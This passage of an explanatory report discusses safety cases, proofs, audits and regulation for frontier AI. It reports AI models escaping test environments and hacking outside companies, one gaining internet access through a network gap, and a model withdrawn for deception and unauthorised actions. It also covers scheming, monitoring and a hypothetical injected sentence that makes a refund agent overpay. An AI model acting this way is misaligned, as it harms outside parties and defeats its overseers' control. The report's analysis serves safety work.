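Guarantees from different groups are most useful when they can be combined, which requires their assumptions to match. In the reservoir example, the gatekeeper may let the AI keep the gates shut for another hour only if the water is no higher than 9 metres. Suppose a neural network reads the level from a camera. The team that builds the gatekeeper assumes the reading is never more than 5 centimetres too low, so it accepts readings up to 8.95 metres. A second team proves only that the reading is never more than 8 centimetres too low, so the gatekeeper could accept a reading when the water is actually at 9.03 metres.

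Both teams' proofs are valid, but together they don't guarantee that the town is safe. At a reading of 8.95 metres the true level could be 9.03, and the water could then reach 10.03 metres before the gates opened. If the teams had agreed beforehand on the maximum measurement error, the gatekeeper's builders could have lowered their limit by 3 centimetres.

Resolution makes a similar argument about theory. A theorem on debate may show that the best strategies are safe, but the theorem is of little use if training never reaches them. Learning theorists might be able to work out which strategies training does reach. ARC's work on explaining networks has produced conjectures that specialists in other areas of mathematics might settle. If such groups exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they have about six chances to learn from each other.

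A larger organisation can also spread some costs. Resolution expects AI companies to restrict access to their newest models, and to ask outside researchers for strong security before sharing those models. Ten teams in one organisation could share the cost of that security instead of each paying for its own, as ten small nonprofits would have to.

Competitors can still cooperate in this way. Song and colleagues point out that Boeing and Airbus share safety information although they compete for the same customers, and say AI developers could likewise share information about some verification methods. Tsimerman says MAISI would be "thrilled to be scooped", so it lacks one common reason for withholding results.

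### The case for independent bets

No route has yet produced a strong guarantee for a frontier model, so nobody knows which one deserves most of the money. Suppose that five routes each have a 10 per cent chance of success, the figure Christiano gives for ARC's most ambitious goals. If their prospects are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If all five rely on the same doubtful assumption, the probability could be as low as 10 per cent. Groups that read the same papers, hire from the same few teams and apply to the same funder are more likely to share such an assumption. The figures are only illustrative, but they show why agreeing too early can harm a field.

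Definitions carry the same risk because early ones are often wrong, as cryptography students learn when they study encryption. If all the groups had adopted one definition of safe AI in 2024, they might now all be proving the wrong property.

Mergers can also weaken the groups that stay outside. Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce and that its hiring may worsen the shortage. It doesn't plan to train people at the start of their careers, who often bring new ideas. It intends to give its research directors wide freedom over their subjects, teams and hiring to preserve variety inside the organisation. The directors all report to Irving, so whether this works will depend on what happens when they disagree about money.

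Groups have the strongest reasons to coordinate on test problems, stated assumptions and reusable specifications, and the strongest reasons to work independently when choosing a method. They can share the first three without agreeing on a method. VNN-COMP entrants already do this with test problems, agreeing on a set and then competing with tools that work in different ways.

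## Would a guarantee made outside the companies reach the systems they deploy?

Frontier companies decide for themselves which models to train and release, so an outside group's result matters only if the companies take it into account. In nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries, such results enter decisions through a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its use. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the developer writes the case before a major decision and a reviewer examines it. The decision then goes to senior managers or a regulator, who treat the system as unsafe unless the argument convinces them otherwise.

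### Where a proof would fit

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "this agent can't reach the internet". Evidence might be a test result, an expert's judgement or a proof. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a case that a general-purpose model meets a numerical target, a chance below one in 10 million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. By the 3/n rule, confirming that figure from experience alone would take 30 million years of operation without such an event. They therefore use tests of the model's dangerous abilities to argue that it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

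That argument stops working once a model has those abilities. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the highest in its own framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The safety case for such a model has to show either that safeguards will contain it or that it won't use its abilities to do harm. A proof about the safeguards would support the first claim. The debate-based sketch from the UK AI Security Institute is meant to support the second.

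Critics of safety cases say they can create false confidence because a good one is very hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that many cases claim a system is "no worse" than some baseline without showing that the baseline is safe. At most a tenth of the studies connected their claims to monitoring after release.

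### A proof and a test in the same argument

Suppose the online shop handles 20,000 conversations a month and its dearest product costs £500. The supplier of the refund agent claims that wrong refunds will cost the shop no more than £10,000 in an average month. The safety case has two parts:

| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No refund exceeds the price paid | A proof about the payment software | True in every conversation |
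| The agent rarely pays a wrong refund | 3,000 test conversations without one | At most one in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence |

The argument multiplies the two limits:

20,000 × 1/1,000 × £500 = £10,000

A better proof would leave the total at £10,000, even if the supplier extended it down to the machine instructions, as Google DeepMind did for Signal. With 30,000 clean test conversations, the total would fall to £1,000.

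How badly the case can fail also depends on the test. If a fraudster publishes a sentence that makes the agent pay a refund every time, the rate of one in 1,000 no longer holds. The proof still limits each refund to £500, but 20,000 refunds would cost £10 million.

The shop can rely less on the test by having software enforce more of the claim. A program could stop all automatic refunds once they reach £50,000 in a month and send later requests to a clerk. The supplier could then prove a monthly limit of £50,000 whatever the agent does. This limit is five times the figure that relied on the test, but it holds against fraudsters. Honest customers might have to wait at the end of a busy month.

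Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish claims based on external controls, such as "the agent can use only approved tools", from claims based on the model's own behaviour, such as "the agent refuses harmful requests". Today's proofs apply almost entirely to claims based on external controls.

### The incidents of summer 2026

Even a claim about external controls depends on how those controls are set up. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments, and some broke into other organisations' systems, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. In the best-known case, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies, according to a report listed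 in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. Anthropic's test environments had been misconfigured, so the models could reach systems that should have been inaccessible.

In September, a model that OpenAI was training found a gap in its network restrictions and gained limited internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

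As far as is publicly known, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a formal proof about these environments, so the incidents aren't failures of formal verification. They do show how much a guarantee can lose when an assumption about the surroundings is wrong. Suppose a safety case proves that a test has at most a one in a million chance of harming outsiders, provided the environment is sealed. If staff misconfigure one environment in 100, the overall guarantee is only:

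P(harm) ≤ 0.000001 + 0.01 ≈ 1%

This is 10,000 times the proven figure. Making the proof ten times stronger would hardly change it, but halving the rate of misconfiguration would halve it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that no company should rely on isolation alone. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, monitors them, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Those attempts are a good way to find wrong assumptions, because an attacking model doesn't have to stay within the designers' description of the system. But monitoring also depends on assumptions. It works best when a model writes out its reasoning in a form people can follow. Mediafax reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

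### Obstacles for outside groups

Many methods that examine a network directly need its weights, which frontier companies keep secret. Secure computing environments could let outsiders run an analysis without being able to copy the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, though only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

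OpenAI went further in November 2026, signing agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors can see material such as training checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo's team of six will spend four months checking, among other things, whether training rewarded the models for working against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Still, a group with a new method for analysing networks would need this kind of access.

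Outside groups also have far less computing power, so they usually can't show that a method works on a model of frontier size. This matters less for methods whose results are easy to check, because a company can do the part that needs the most computing power and publish a proof that anyone can verify. Google DeepMind's work on Signal followed roughly this pattern. It matters more for ARC, whose software would have to follow a network throughout training, which no outside group could do without a company's cooperation.

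A guaranteed design may also be slower or less useful than an ordinary one. Companies have shown that they will accept some loss of efficiency. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI estimates its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers, and says tighter security has significantly delayed its research. However, OpenAI accepted these measures after an embarrassing incident, and they don't make the finished model less capable. A gatekeeper that blocked a fifth of customers' legitimate requests would be much harder to sell.

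Time pressure may be the most serious obstacle. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn and complained that launches were too rushed for enough care to be taken, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra, and a proof about one model's weights doesn't apply to the next model's. Fast releases therefore favour guarantees for the software around a model, which still hold when the model changes, as long as the company doesn't change that software just as often.

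### Would companies make a strong safety case?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2025 that companies probably won't make high-assurance safety cases where they matter most, for AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task that can be done on a computer. He suggested a standard that a company should cause at most a 0.25 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe over its whole lifetime. He thought a company that built such AI within four years would have less than a 20 per cent chance of showing that it met this standard.

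One of his reasons is that the company would have to protect its model from theft by the most capable intelligence services, and he doubts any company could do this in time without crippling its own work.

His other main reason is *scheming*, in which an AI hides its real aims until it can act on them. Greenblatt thinks it would be hard to rule out with current tests. Even if all the evidence were favourable, which he considers unlikely, he might still put the chance of scheming at about 3 per cent. The company would then have to cut the risk about twelvefold to reach 0.25 per cent. It could try to restrict and monitor the AI so closely that a schemer could do no damage, but he thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that even a tenfold reduction by this method is infeasible.

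Earlier AI systems could speed up the safety work. Greenblatt estimates that, on optimistic assumptions, they would add the equivalent of six years of research. But five of those years would come from systems so capable that the company would need a safety case for them too.

He also expects companies to go ahead without a strong safety case. Waiting for one could take many years, and a company that waited alone would fall behind. He thinks a relatively responsible company often shouldn't wait, because it can do more to reduce the danger from others if it keeps up with them. Tests designed for a safety case may then achieve little, since a bad result wouldn't change what anyone does.

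These probabilities are one researcher's judgement, and other experts could reasonably choose different ones. The argument depends less on the exact numbers than on the claim that competition limits how long a company will wait. Events in 2026 provide some evidence about that claim.

### What OpenAI has proposed and done

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that "structured safety documentation" should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star." OpenAI acknowledged that making a safety case for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

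The guidelines cover the training itself, containment and monitoring. They also set out a procedure for approving a run, which 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and giving an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Each of them can veto the run.
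4. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run it affects.

The dissent and the pause are valuable because they allow for the safety case being wrong. But the guidelines don't cover the use of a finished model inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi calls them a good list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. A safety case has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and it might not be if the list omits an important precaution.

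By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases as a process and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers. It had also abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed more deception and more actions beyond what users had authorised. No complete safety case for a frontier training run appears to be public, so outsiders can't judge how strong the arguments are or whether any include a proof.

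These events partly contradict Greenblatt. A bad test result changed what a company did, and OpenAI accepted delays that its competitors had not imposed on it. But its pauses lasted days or weeks, while he had argued that companies wouldn't stop for years. He also allowed that clear evidence of danger might change attitudes. OpenAI's procedure requires documentation, but nothing it has published commits it to a numerical limit as strict as 0.25 per cent.

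His view that companies had little interest in coordinating now looks dated. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. OpenAI has proposed that all developers be required to show adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that the proposal doesn't specify the exact threshold or how to pass the check. An outside group with a good method could help settle both, and a common rule would remove some of the competitive disadvantage of using that method.

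Containment is probably the most promising opportunity for an outside guarantee. IT之家 reports that OpenAI says it can now stop a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an order. "No output more than 35 seconds after the order" is a precise specification for ordinary software, so the groups that verify Signal's code could try to prove that the software meets it. The proof would cover only what happens after the order, and someone or something would still have to notice the problem and give that order.

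### Audits with defined levels of assurance

Outsiders have little reason to trust a safety case that only the company has read. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose regular audits of frontier companies and define four levels of assurance. They also give their own loose estimates of the costs.

| Level | What the auditors do | Cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Test one system for several weeks, largely from outside | $300,000–600,000 | Anything the company conceals |
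| 2: moderate | Spend months on several systems, repeat some of the company's tests and interview staff | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Follow the company for years, with full access to its models | Several million dollars a year | Deception that involves compromised monitoring or hardware |
| 4: very high | Continuously check hardware, records and sites for signs of cheating | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

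In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only level 1 achievable immediately. They recommended it for all frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if investment began soon. The assessments at OpenAI resemble level 2 in length and access, but each covers a limited set of questions, while level 2 also includes a broader review of the company's practices.

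The levels describe how confident the auditors are in their conclusion, not how safe the system is. An auditor at level 4 could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. In the refund example, a level 3 audit could confirm that the supplier ran 3,000 test conversations and installed the proven payment software, but the bound would still be one wrong refund in 1,000.

A mathematical guarantee and an audit are therefore both needed. The proof shows what follows from its assumptions, and auditors can check whether the company's systems satisfy them. Brundage and colleagues warn that safe components can form an unsafe whole and that a small change, such as giving a model a new tool, can make earlier findings misleading. They want every finding to list its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true. At level 4, they would also use formally verified software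 for the records of what a company's computers have done. That would be another use for outside groups' results, and it wouldn't require proving anything about a neural network.

### Whether the law requires a guarantee

Buhl and colleagues cite nuclear power, petrochemical plants and railways as industries where a regulator has to accept a company's safety case before granting it a licence to operate. Britain's Ministry of Defence requires a safety case for all the equipment it buys.

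We found no law or regulator that demands a quantitative guarantee for a frontier model. The closest requirements concern how companies manage risk. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework describes processes for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from models the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally. This is one company's account of its obligations, so it isn't enough to establish exactly what the two regimes require.

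Stricter rules may follow. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national requirements that depend on a model's capabilities (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Such a rule could require a safety case for the most capable models and let the regulator decide how strong the evidence must be.

Buhl and colleagues think this flexibility suits AI, because a law that prescribed particular methods might soon be out of date. But a weak case may pass if the regulator lacks the expertise to challenge it. A regulator also can't sensibly demand a failure rate of one in 10 million for a whole model while nobody knows how to show that a model meets it. It could start with narrower claims that developers can already prove, such as limits on the payments an agent can make, and require tests and audits for the rest.
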